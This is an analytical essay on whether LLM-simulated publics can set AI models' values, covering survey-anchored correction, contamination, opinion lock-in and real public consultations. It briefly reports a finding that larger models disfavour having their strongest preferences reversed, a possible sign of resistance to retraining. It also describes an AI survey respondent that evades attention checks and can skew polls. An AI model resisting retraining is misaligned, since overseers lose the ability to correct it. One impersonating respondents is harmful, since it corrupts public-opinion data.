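*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) sets out when economists can treat a model's output as data. If a researcher is testing the model's predictions, the test material must not have been in its training data. A researcher who uses the output to estimate something, such as an average or the effect of a policy, needs a validation sample, which is a random subset of cases that people have measured in the usual way.

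Ludwig and colleagues apply the second condition to simulated survey respondents. In their view, simulated people can "amplify" a sample of real ones but not fully replace it. They prove that a model can safely replace the real measurement in every study only if it reproduces that measurement exactly. Even small errors can correlate with whatever the researcher is studying, such as the gap between two parties.

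They also asked several OpenAI models to label 10,000 bills from the US Congress by topic. Changing the model or the prompt changed the apparent relationship between a bill's topic and its sponsor, and sometimes reversed its direction. They then drew samples of 5,000 bills and corrected the models' labels using human labels for 250 of them. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased whichever model and prompt they used, and 125 human labels gave similar results.

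Correcting a simulated assembly with real survey answers makes its outcome harder to manipulate. Without the correction, a developer who can choose among dozens of prompts could keep trying until the simulated public approves of what the developer wanted. With it, every prompt produces an estimate of the same real share, and a bad prompt mainly makes the estimate less precise. The developer still has to commit to a prompt before seeing the corrected results, since anyone who tries enough prompts can pick one whose estimate favors them by chance.

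Adding the models' labels to the human labels always made the estimates about bills more accurate, whereas simulated survey answers have added very little. This is probably because a model can find a bill's topic in its text but has to infer a person's opinion from a census profile that doesn't include it.

A developer could avoid all this by defining the target as whatever the simulator outputs. Ludwig and colleagues observe that this definition makes the estimate automatically valid, but that the estimate no longer measures what the researcher cared about. An assembly that used this definition would have to give up its claim to represent the public.

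### Correcting groups as well as totals

Applying the same correction to everyone fixes the overall estimate but not the errors for each group. Suppose the simulator overstates support for a carbon tax by 2 points among Democrats and 18 points among Republicans, and the two groups are the same size. Overall support is then overstated by 10 points. Subtracting 10 points from both groups' estimates corrects the total but leaves Democrats 8 points too low and Republicans 8 points too high.

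Krsteski and colleagues saw a milder version of this on the question about food. They applied one overall correction to a simulation and checked the error for seven groups. It fell for six of them, including men (from 13.9% to 8.7%), but rose for women (from 4.6% to 7.3%).

The developer can instead calculate a separate gap for each group, then combine the corrected results according to each group's share of the population. This works well for a few large groups. But if a survey of 500 people covers 20 groups, each group has about 25 respondents, and the standard error for a group split evenly on a question is 10 percentage points. Correcting small groups requires either surveying many more people or oversampling the groups that matter most.

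### Training the simulator on surveys

Correcting the totals doesn't change the simulator itself, so a developer who wants better individual answers can train it on survey data instead. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes how Kolluri and colleagues trained two open models on about 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 people. The models' errors on experiments they hadn't seen were 30% and 26% lower than GPT-4o's. *Survey Transfer Learning* (2025) similarly uses patterns learned from one large American survey to predict answers in another.

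This kind of training doesn't guarantee accuracy on a new question. In the study by Krsteski and colleagues, a simulator trained on thousands of questions from an American opinion panel had the largest uncorrected error, mostly because it did badly on the question about food. Developers still need to test or correct trained simulators with survey answers that weren't used in training.

When real answers are limited, most should go to correction rather than training. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers to the food question between the two in several ways. The error was lowest with 200 for training and 800 for correction. Using more for training made the estimates more precise but also more biased.

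### An anchored simulated assembly

In an anchored simulated assembly, the developer corrects the simulated results with real answers before training, then tests the retrained model against real people. Nobody appears to have run one. The plan below uses invented numbers and adapts the 2025 experiment, adding the checks it lacked.

1. The developer chooses 300 contested policies and asks about a world with each policy and a world without it. Each question then means the same thing to a person as to an AI system. The developer picks 60 of the policies at random for the final test. They appear nowhere in the training, so the test covers new subjects and not just new pairings of familiar ones.

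2. A survey organisation recruits 3,000 randomly chosen adults, including people who support neither party. Each answers 50 of the 300 questions, which gives 500 real answers per question. The organisation keeps the answers to the 60 test questions until training is over, so that nobody can adjust the prompts to suit them.

3. For each of the other 240 questions, the simulator answers as the 500 real respondents and as 10,000 other people. Both sets of profiles must contain the same items. Using a large existing survey for the 10,000 would allow the profiles to include real party membership. The developer then calculates the gap and the weight for each question and publishes both. A weight near zero would show that the figure comes from the survey and owes nothing to the simulation.

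4. The corrected shares become the target preferences. In the carbon tax case, training at full weight would now aim for 0.52 instead of 0.62, with the same loss function that Mazeika and colleagues used. The developer also trains one copy of the model on the uncorrected shares and another on the survey's shares alone. Comparing the three shows what the correction achieved and whether the simulation was worth including.

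5. The survey organisation releases the remaining answers, and the developer puts the 60 test questions to the original model and all the retrained ones. The models answer without a persona, with the options in both orders. The developer compares the probability that each model gives to a policy with the share of real people who support it. Because of sampling error, even a perfect model would be off by nearly 2 points on average.

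The developer can also use the final test to measure how much of the original leaning remains after the whole procedure, by calculating pass-through as before but with the retrained model's answers in place of the simulated public's. If the model does well on the 240 training questions and badly on the 60 new ones, the developer can claim to have matched public opinion only on the policies in the survey.

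The 2025 experiment measured success mainly by agreement with the simulator. Wherever the correction was large, such agreement would be a bad sign. For example, a model that had learned the corrected target for the carbon tax would differ from the simulated public by 10 points. If the developer uses the retrained model to simulate the citizens in another round, a new survey is needed, because Taori and Hashimoto's limit on drift holds only while people keep supplying new answers.

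## Where does a survey anchor stop working?

A survey anchor works for questions that real people have answered. For other questions, the developer has to guess the simulator's error from its error on the surveyed ones, and there is little evidence that such guesses are accurate. An anchor can also be unreliable if the model has memorised the survey or if machines wrote some of the answers, though new questions and careful recruitment avoid much of this problem. If chatbots are changing what people think, correcting the simulator with a survey can't undo that, because the survey measures opinion after the change.

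### Questions that no survey has asked

Many of the outcomes used to set a model's values are ones pollsters rarely ask about, such as AI systems gaining citizenship. For these, a developer could average the simulator's error over surveyed questions, such as those about carbon taxes, and subtract that average from the simulator's other estimates.

Suppose the simulator overstates support by 6 points on average, and its errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 10 points. The typical error on a new question is then $\sqrt{6^2+10^2}=11.7$ points before the borrowed correction and 10 points after it, because the correction removes the average error but not the variation between questions. A developer can expect even this small improvement only if the new question resembles the surveyed ones. An error measured on tax policy, for example, may not apply to AI citizenship. The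 developer can ensure this resemblance by choosing the surveyed questions at random from the full list.

Pass-through offers a more ambitious correction, because a developer can measure the model's default on any question without asking anyone. If $s$ is the simulated share, $m$ the default and $\beta$ the pass-through measured on other questions, then real support should be

$$h=\frac{s-\beta m}{1-\beta}=\frac{62-0.4\times80}{1-0.4}=50$$

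This gives exactly the right answer in the carbon tax example only because the calculation assumes the simulator makes no other errors. Dividing by 0.6 would turn an unrelated error of 10 points into one of 17. In the Korean comparison the unrelated errors were large, so this formula would probably have made the estimates worse.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, keep the estimate unchanged and widen the confidence interval around it. They start with questions that real people have answered and build an interval for each from a small number of simulated answers. They increase that number until the intervals miss too many of the real results. For a new question, they use the largest number reached before that happened. A poor simulator gets a small number and therefore a wide interval. For yes-or-no questions, the number also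 estimates how many real people the simulator is worth.

The method guarantees coverage on average across questions similar to the calibration questions, but not for any particular question. When Huang and colleagues tested several models on social opinions and educational tests, accuracy differed substantially between the two. Training also needs a single target, so a very wide interval is mainly useful to the developer as a reason not to train on that question.

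Language models can predict a person's answer poorly even when given their answers to closely related questions. In their Taiwanese study, Ku and colleagues gave the models each person's answer to at least one question related to the one they had to predict. For the question about independence or unification, the models had three related answers, covering the person's national identity and their views on the pace of unification and of independence. They still did worse on this question than on any other subject, possibly because safety training made them hedge. The same models slightly outperformed a statistical method trained on the survey when predicting which party people thought would best improve welfare, so a developer who had tested them only on that question would have had no warning of their poor performance on the independence question.

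In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 answer 22 new questions as residents of the Baltimore area. On a 100-point scale, the average error was 5 points for questions about connectivity and 17 for questions about neighbourhoods. The simulated average was 19 points too high on a question about how hard it would be to find an equivalent home, and 19 points too low on one about knowing neighbours by name. Those two errors average to zero, so subtracting their average would correct neither.

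Some evidence is more encouraging. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) gave models real people's answers to one questionnaire and had the models fill in another. The simulated links between questionnaires correlated with the human ones at about 0.70 to 0.73 in three families of models. But the newest of three Llama releases did worst on two of the three main measures, so a developer can't assume that a correction will still work after a model upgrade.

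The American Association for Public Opinion Research, a professional body for pollsters, commissioned *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report on these practices. In it, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) warn that good performance on a superficially similar task doesn't establish validity on a new one. They see particularly serious risks in using synthetic responses for anything beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory work.

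A developer could close much of the gap by asking people about the missing outcomes. A survey could rank the 2025 assembly's 373 outcomes without covering every pair. Each vote compares two outcomes, so including each outcome in 500 real votes would take about 93,000 votes. Fewer than 1,900 people could provide them by casting 50 votes each. This would cover the list, but a deployed model will also encounter situations that aren't on it.

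People may also have no opinion. Bafna and colleagues found that 56% of real residents knew nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with a predicted 4%. A simulator would probably make the same mistake about AI citizenship, attributing firm opinions to people who have never considered it. A real survey can avoid this by offering "don't know" as an answer, but a forced choice between two outcomes has no such option.

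### When a good match is only memory

Published survey results may be in a model's training text, so a simulator that matches an old poll may just be reproducing memorized results. If it is off by 2 points on published polls and by 12 on new questions, a developer who calibrates it on the published polls will correct for only 2 of the 12 points.

A simulator that has memorized a recent poll on the carbon tax may estimate responses to that question quite well. If it has memorized older polls, the developer can still correct its estimate with newly collected answers to the same question, because the developer measures whatever error remains. Memorization does harm when the developer treats a memorized result as evidence that the simulator can predict public opinion, and then relies on the simulator for other questions.

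*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tests whether a model can recite survey questions, but notes that this rules out only one form of leakage. Using a survey conducted after the model's training is safer. Ahnert and colleagues added data from the 2025 German election because the older surveys in their comparison might have been in the training data.

Bafna and colleagues went further by registering their predictions before anyone had answered the questions. They built 1,271 simulated residents from real people's answers to the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, using 258 answers per person. In July 2026 they published the model's predictions for 22 new questions, and the survey then collected answers from 1,161 residents.

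The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Two simple statistical predictions based on the 2025 answers had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.19. Memory of the 2024 results doesn't explain the simulation's performance, because removing the ten of the 22 questions that had appeared in that year's survey raised its correlation to 0.80.

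But a simulated assembly needs the right share of people giving each answer, and the distributions of simulated and real answers differed significantly on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 75% of simulated residents said they would prefer to live in their current home in three years, compared with 30% of real ones. The simulation also failed to predict which questions would divide conservatives from liberals (the correlation was 0.08), partly because the two groups hardly differed on these mostly local questions. Rankings of the questions by the size of this divide correlated at only 0.35 even between two random halves of the real sample.

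Each simulated resident was also based on far more information than a census profile provides. The study therefore shows that a simulator can, to some extent, predict answers to new questions when it has detailed information about each person, but it doesn't show that the 2025 assembly's profiles would have been enough.

Training knowledge can also affect role-play when the persona isn't supposed to have it. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) had personas rate real items they supposedly knew nothing about, along with similar-looking invented ones. A persona without that knowledge would have no reason to rate the two kinds differently, but across 145,560 ratings from five models, some difference remained whatever the instructions. In a smaller test with two models, personas told they didn't know the items never claimed to recognise them, so asking a persona what it knows won't reveal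 the problem. The influence of the real facts varied with the type of question, so the effects can cancel out when researchers pool all the questions. The simulation can then match human totals while the bias remains.

### When the respondents use chatbots

The correction assumes that the "real" answers come from people. Suppose a fraction $c$ of respondents paste in the answers of a chatbot with the same default as the simulator. The survey then measures

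$$h_{\text{survey}}=(1-c)\,h+c\,m$$

and its error is $c(m-h)$. Correcting the simulated public to match this survey therefore gives a target with a pass-through of $c$. In the carbon tax example, 1% contamination moves the survey's figure from 50% to 50.3%, and 8% moves it to 52.4%. The simulator also looks better than it is. With 8% contamination, its measured pass-through would be 0.35 instead of 0.40.

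Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for chatbot use among 250 American participants in a survey about drones in July and August 2025. They recorded copying and pasting and asked participants whether they had used AI. In the basic five-minute version, these two signs flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform popular with academics, and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers could not independently confirm who had used a chatbot. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been separate people.

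Flagged participants gave different opinions from the others on six of the nine multiple-choice questions. For instance, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces. But Xu and Malkin can't tell whether chatbots chose those answers or the participants clicked carelessly. Careless clicking is quite likely, because only 67% of the flagged group passed a comprehension check that chatbots passed easily, compared with 91% of the others. If the participants did click carelessly, the calculation above is too pessimistic about the model's default, but random clicks would also distort the survey.

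A preprint described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* found much lower rates. It tested about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and flagged fewer than 1%. On Mechanical Turk, it flagged about 16% of 400 responses. The detector had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, which outside researchers can't examine.

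The two studies' results probably differ because they counted different things. Xu and Malkin mainly looked for people getting help with written answers, while Prolific's study looked for surveys that software had completed. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks and could be instructed to shift a poll's result. This doesn't show how often such software is used in real surveys.

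In *Reply to Westwood*, an unpublished paper that the journal rejected, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that passing a survey's checks is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a platform that monitors its members. The distinction is fair, though one of the five authors works for Prolific and another has advised it.

Researchers don't always remove the suspect answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online said they had seen some produced by language models. Five of the 44 used automated detectors, and about one in seven had kept suspect answers without any special treatment.

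Human fraud can be just as damaging. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, one researcher found that apparent bots were often people in other countries answering surveys for money. Even answers they write themselves don't belong in a survey of the American public.

A developer can reduce all these problems by inviting people at random from the population instead of letting anyone sign up, and by recording how they enter their answers. Asking participants not to use AI may also help. None of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked appeared to use it, compared with four of the 50 who weren't asked, though the difference could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well, since 29% of the responses were then irrelevant or just "yes" or "no".

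*Plausible but Not Valid* warns that researchers may publish synthetic answers as if they were human and that later models may train on them. The reference data would then contain the same errors as the simulations, so comparing the two would no longer reveal them. Developers should therefore keep some carefully collected human answers separate from all other data.

### When people learn their opinions from models

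An honest, uncontaminated survey could still reflect a model's leaning if the respondents have picked it up from chatbots. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with apparent authority, then learn them again from people who have become more confident in them. They call the result "lock-in", meaning that a belief becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge.

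In this mathematical model, users estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy but unbiased evidence. An AI adviser combines the users' beliefs and reports the result to them. Each user treats that report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own belief, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from the users' inflated confidence and passes it on.

Let $N-1$ be the number of users, $\lambda_1$ the weight the AI gives each user's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight each user gives the AI's. Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Lock-in occurs when

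$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

because early evidence, including its random errors, then compounds faster than new evidence can arrive. The group becomes confident in a wrong answer with probability 1. At or below the threshold, it eventually finds the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, so it doesn't take much trust. It doesn't take a biased AI either.

The main weakness is the assumption that nobody notices the double counting. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in. The theorem also concerns questions with a true answer, and the public isn't trying to discover a true level of support for a carbon tax. Early accidents could still become entrenched in public opinion in a similar way.

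Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The copies held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted another copy that could see the whole group's views. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people because the participants were simulated. In the Korean debates described earlier, simulated citizens changed sides nearly as often alone as they did in conversation with others.

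The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend also bent downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, updates were associated with lower variety in all six versions of the analysis, but the association was statistically significant in only two.

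Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, and they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might be better at certain tasks and attract different requests. Chatbot messages are also a poor measure of what people believe. The study gives a reason to run randomised experiments, but it doesn't show that chatbots have changed public opinion on any policy.

Suppose public support for the carbon tax starts at 50%, the chatbot everyone uses stays at 80%, and the public moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards it each year. Support would reach 53% after one year and 62% after five. Surveys would show the gap between the model and the public shrinking from 30 points to 18, although the model hadn't changed. A developer might mistake this for progress in alignment.

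Anchoring would limit the drift. If the developer surveyed the public after the first year and trained the chatbot to match, both would be at 53%, and the chatbot would stop shifting people's views in either direction. The 3-point shift would remain, because the survey can't distinguish it from any other change of mind. If people also used other companies' chatbots, those could keep shifting their views.

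Even then, a survey anchors the model to what people currently think, including where they disagree with it. People can react to a higher fuel bill or a flooded street, which a simulator training on its own answers has no information about. Newspapers, churches and politicians have always shaped public opinion too, and polls are still useful. But the developer of a popular chatbot influences the survey meant to check its own work. To measure that influence, researchers could randomly vary the chatbot answers that people see and compare their opinions later. Qiu and colleagues suggest doing this with a browser extension, so that researchers could run the experiment without a company's help.

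### Errors in the survey itself

The statistical correction removes the gap between the simulator and the survey, so any bias in the survey carries over into the target preferences. Suppose the public is evenly divided on the carbon tax, but 10% of supporters answer the survey and only 8% of opponents do. The survey will show 55.6% support, however many people the developer invites. Weighting by age, education and region helps only if those characteristics explain the difference in response rates. If supporters are more willing to talk about climate policy, much of the error will remain, and the confidence interval won't reflect it.

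The wording of the question matters too. A question about "a carbon tax" may get a different answer from one that mentions a rebate, and the developer has to decide which version the model should learn.

A survey also records people's first answers rather than their considered judgment, and the two may differ greatly on a subject as unfamiliar as AI citizenship. A developer who wants considered judgment would need to anchor the model to a real deliberation, which costs much more per person and can cover far fewer questions.

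## Is a biased simulated public better than none?

A biased simulated public can be better than leaving a model's preferences as they are, but on contested questions it can be worse than training the model to take no side. Even an accurate simulation can't give a developer the authority that comes from asking people, so it is easier to defend as preparation for consulting them than as a substitute.

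### Why defenders call it the lesser evil

A developer who decides against simulating the public still releases a model with preferences, and the writers and raters who shaped those preferences were not chosen to represent the public. Mazeika and colleagues argue for intervening mainly because models develop undesirable values when developers leave them unchecked. GPT-4o, for example, values lives differently by country, a ranking the public never voted for.

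Mazeika and colleagues also found a possible reason to act early. For pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked, they measured how it rated a future in which its preference had reversed. The larger the model, the more it tended to mark down reversals of its strongest preferences. They say this doesn't show that present models actively resist retraining, so it's weak support for acting early.

Simulations are also cheap to repeat. The 2025 assembly cast about 76,000 votes, which would take about 2,200 real people at 34 votes each. A company that trains large models can easily afford a survey of that size once, but it would have to recruit a new set of people each time it reworded the questions, added a thousand outcomes or wanted to consult another country.

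A developer can publish a simulation's profiles, prompts and votes, and anyone can rerun it if the simulator is openly available, as Llama was. A private meeting about a model's values leaves no such record. Publication has already been useful, because critics would not know about the instructions on how Democrats and Republicans should vote if Mazeika and colleagues hadn't published the prompt. But readers still can't tell from a published prompt why the model voted as it did.

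Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, make a broader case for simulated research participants. They point out that human data have faults too, because some people decline to take part, others give answers that make them look good, and many researchers can't afford large samples. They cite two especially encouraging results. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had an adjusted correlation of 0.91 with the real effects, compared with 0.84 for laypeople's. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 people for one to two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model, which predicted their survey answers 85% as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did.

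We can't infer much about the 2025 assembly from either result. Predicting how far a message will shift opinion is different from predicting how many people already hold that opinion. And Park and colleagues gave their model a long interview with each person, while the assembly's simulator had only a short profile.

For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where mistakes usually do less harm. They count complete studies without human participants among the hardest applications. A simulated assembly that sets training targets is such a study, and its mistakes end up in a product. They mention training new AI systems as a possible benefit, but their argument supports improving the method first.

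### Better than which alternative?

The lesser-evil argument compares a simulated public with the model's default, but a developer could also train the model to be indifferent. The Korean comparison by Jang and colleagues allows a rough test of all three. The table uses their personas' pre-debate votes on the seven policy questions the personas debated.

| Training target | Average gap from the survey (points) |
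|---|---|
| The model's default | 41 |
| Votes of simulated citizens | 30 |
| An even split on every question | 9 |

The simulated public comes closer to Korean opinion than the default does, as defenders would expect. But setting every target to 50%, which requires no knowledge of Korean opinion, would have come much closer than either.

This result depends on the questions, because real support was between 51% and 70% on all seven. An even split would be a terrible target where nearly everyone agrees, as in a choice between a kayak and an asteroid strike, but nobody needs an assembly to settle that choice. The worry about laundering mainly concerns questions that divide the public, and on those a simulation has to be quite accurate to beat an even split.

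Indifference isn't neutral in every sense. Somebody still has to decide which questions count as contested, and a model that is indifferent about a carbon tax treats a climate scientist's priorities and an oil company's as equally good. A model that is indifferent between saving a life in Japan and one in the United States treats the two lives as equal, which is a moral position many people would endorse.

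Retraining a model on simulated votes can also damage good defaults. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models strongly disfavoured outcomes that would give them coercive power over people. Training on a simulated public's votes for a long list of outcomes could weaken good preferences like that one as well as bad ones, so a developer should retrain only where there is evidence that the default is worse.

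### Nobody was asked

Critics of simulated participants object to more than inaccuracy. Agnew and colleagues (2024) reviewed proposals to replace people with language models and concluded that the proposals "ignore and ultimately conflict with foundational values of work with human participants" (quoted in Anthis et al.).

One argument for real participation is that people who dislike a result may still accept it if a fair procedure gave them the same chance as everyone else to influence it. This matters if, as the philosopher Iason Gabriel holds, developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair rather than for the one true moral theory. A simulation gives nobody a chance to influence the result. For example, a farmer who thinks the carbon tax question ignores rural transport can't say so, because he doesn't know that a model was used to vote on his behalf.

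A defender can reply that nobody consents to a model's default either, and that companies make many decisions without consulting the public. This is a good answer to the objection that simulated votes make the training illegitimate, but it doesn't justify calling the simulated voters "citizens". A developer who says "we used a model's estimate of public opinion" only has to show that the estimate is good, while one who says "a citizen assembly chose these values" is claiming that people had a say. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter showed how easily the second description can replace the first.

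A simulation might also discourage real consultation. A company that can announce the views of a "representative assembly" for the price of some computing time has less reason to recruit a real one. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether it happens. If it does, the simulation should be compared with the consultation the company would otherwise have run, and the argument that a biased public is better than none no longer applies.

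Audrey Tang (2026), Taiwan's first digital minister, has a different objection. In a July interview, Tang compared letting digital twins deliberate for people to sending a digital double to the gym with your membership card. The double gets strong, but you lose your muscles and your friends. Tang prefers a process in which every step goes back to the community, so that people do the deliberating. In a May 2026 conversation, Tang drew on a distinction by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute between complementary tools, which leave people at least as capable when the tools are taken away, and competitive tools, which leave them less capable.

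The comparison is persuasive if the main purpose of an assembly is to make people better at governing themselves. But a developer setting target preferences also needs a result, and people don't have to deliberate themselves to produce one. Most people never sit in a citizens' assembly, so a simulation wouldn't deprive them of practice. The objection is strongest when a simulation replaces a process that many people would have joined.

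David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how public participation changed the debate over an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first. Patients and donor families then joined with different ideas of what was fair, and the groups eventually reached a compromise that most could accept. The process took at least ten years. A developer that releases several models a year can't wait that long, but a simulation of the experts' early debate would have left out the patients and donor families who changed it.

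### When real people wrote the rules

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on rules that came from the public. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after moderation.

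The researchers grouped participants by their voting patterns, which produced two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. They then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group would agree with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=P(\text{agree}\mid A,s)\times P(\text{agree}\mid B,s)$$

The researchers took the statements with the highest group-aware consensus (GAC) scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. If everyone in one group agreed with a statement, at least 72% of the other group had to agree too. If both groups agreed at the same rate, each needed about 85% agreement.

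*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule. The concern about minorities is reasonable, but the test is much stricter than a majority vote because the larger group couldn't pass a statement alone. A minority spread across both groups could still lose. The test also drops most of the statements on which the groups disagreed, so the public's rules don't settle the sort of contested choices a simulated assembly is supposed to decide.

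Huang and colleagues, not a language model, turned the statements into rules. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They also wrote 21 example statements to start the vote, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing list of principles. They think these examples made little difference among 275 statements, but acknowledge that their choices throughout the process could have affected how well the rules represented the public.

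In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a language model compares possible responses and chooses the one that better fits a written principle. The model therefore decides what "respectful" means in each case. The researchers also left it to decide what to do when two principles conflict. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet tested how closely a model trained this way follows each principle.

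The researchers trained a second model on Anthropic's own principles and kept everything else the same. The two models scored about equally on general knowledge and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. They also responded differently in some conversations. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer.

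On political survey questions, the model trained on the public's principles matched every ideological group 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the model trained on Anthropic's principles. Huang and colleagues believe this is because it declined to give opinions more often, probably due to the public's rules about impartiality. Consulting people therefore made the model less like them politically, but the participants may have wanted a chatbot that keeps out of politics. A simulated assembly voting on a carbon tax would not have revealed this, because its members would be choosing a policy rather than deciding whether an AI system should have a preference.

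This exercise also had sampling problems. The researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because their answers in early trials had caused data problems. They cite a March 2023 survey in which only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public. They also couldn't balance the sample by race. Using real participants doesn't guarantee a representative sample, though the exclusions here are at least easy to see.

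OpenAI instead used public views to revise a written policy, its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In August 2025 it reported surveying more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave, comparing their views with the Model Spec, and changing parts of it where the two differed. The company still decided which changes to adopt. People can easily read and dispute each change, but changing the document doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

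### Language models in the room with people

In 2024, Taiwan held what it called an alignment assembly on fraudulent online advertising and deepfakes. According to Tang, the organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people to match the population. The participants deliberated online in groups of ten, with an AI system that showed transcripts, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. An idea advanced only if everyone in the group could accept it.

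This assembly dealt with public policy, but the same format could also be used to set a model's values. The assembly also shows how a developer can use language models without giving them votes. A summary can still favour one side, so participants need to be able to see and correct it. Tang calls this use of models assistive intelligence and sees no need to rush towards autonomous "in-silico conversation".

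The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in 2024, gives the model a larger role. Participants write their opinions on a question, and one language model drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the program counts those predictions as votes. The participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. In the study, participants endorsed the system's statements more than statements written by human mediators.

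The predicted rankings are simulated votes, but the system bases them on each participant's own words, and the participant can reject the result. A bad prediction therefore wastes some of a participant's time instead of directly shaping a training target. The system still isn't neutral, because it gave minority views more than proportional weight after participants had submitted their criticisms. Some people would consider this a fault and others a safeguard.

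Real assemblies on AI also need tasks that suit them. A few weekends of discussion could help members set acceptable levels of risk, decide in advance what a company may do in an emergency, and later judge whether it kept to those limits, but wouldn't prepare them to diagnose a technical failure overnight. To help shape a model's preferences, an assembly could choose general principles and discuss a few dozen hard cases, while a survey covered the longer list of outcomes.

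Participants need to know what their work will change. In Tokyo in July 2026, Tang argued that organisers who ask for people's time should commit in advance to how that input will affect decisions. Without that commitment, a developer can ignore a real assembly as easily as it can rerun a simulated one.

### Smaller jobs for simulated citizens

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) falls between the defenders and the critics. It argues that simulations help social science mainly by uncovering patterns and suggesting hypotheses, and that researchers should claim only what they have validated. One reason it gives is that simulated people tend to be alike.

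Before a public consultation, a developer could use simulated citizens to draft example statements from many viewpoints. It could also run thousands of simulated votes to check that the software works and to see how different cut-offs would affect the final list of rules. These uses don't require accurate simulated votes, and errors do little harm if real people can reject the drafts and add their own. If they can't, the simulator's bias will still affect the result by shaping which statements people vote on.

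Simulations are less useful for finding out what will confuse people. In early trials of *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants who saw no example statements often proposed off-topic ones. A simulated trial might have missed this, because a language model can already describe a chatbot and predict what researchers tend to want. In a similar mistake, Bafna and colleagues' simulation of Baltimore residents predicted that nearly all of them would know about a particular neighbourhood.

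Predicting where people will disagree falls somewhere in between. Simulators often exaggerate the differences between groups or get them wrong. A developer could still use the results as a list of possible disagreements to investigate, since a false alarm only adds a few survey questions. Missing a real disagreement is more serious, because the developer might never ask about it.

### If the simulation were perfect

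Suppose a simulator reproduced the public's answer to every question exactly. It would not launder bias, stereotype groups or leave out minorities. Training on the simulated votes would produce the same model as training on real ones, so anyone who cares only about the model's behaviour would have no reason to prefer a survey.

The developer would still choose the questions and decide whose views count. A perfect simulation of Americans would not show what people in Norway or Japan want, though they may use the same model. If Americans valued American lives more than foreign ones, training on that simulation would give the model the same preference. Tang argues that governments should commit in advance not to do certain things, such as censoring everything online, even if the public votes for them. A developer needs similar limits whether its public is real or simulated.

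With a simulated public, nobody would have agreed to anything, either. Even a perfect election forecast wouldn't be a reason to cancel the election, because voting also gives people the power to choose who governs and remove them later. Simulated citizens could object to a question if the developer told them to, but only the developer would see the objection, and the developer could delete the transcript. Real participants can refuse to answer, complain to a journalist or organise others who feel the same way.

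The strength of people's claim to be consulted depends on what the model does. Few people would expect a vote on a chatbot's favourite painting. They would have a stronger claim to be consulted about a model that helps decide who receives public benefits, even if the company could predict their answers perfectly. Because opinions change, the company could only confirm that its predictions were still perfect by asking people again.
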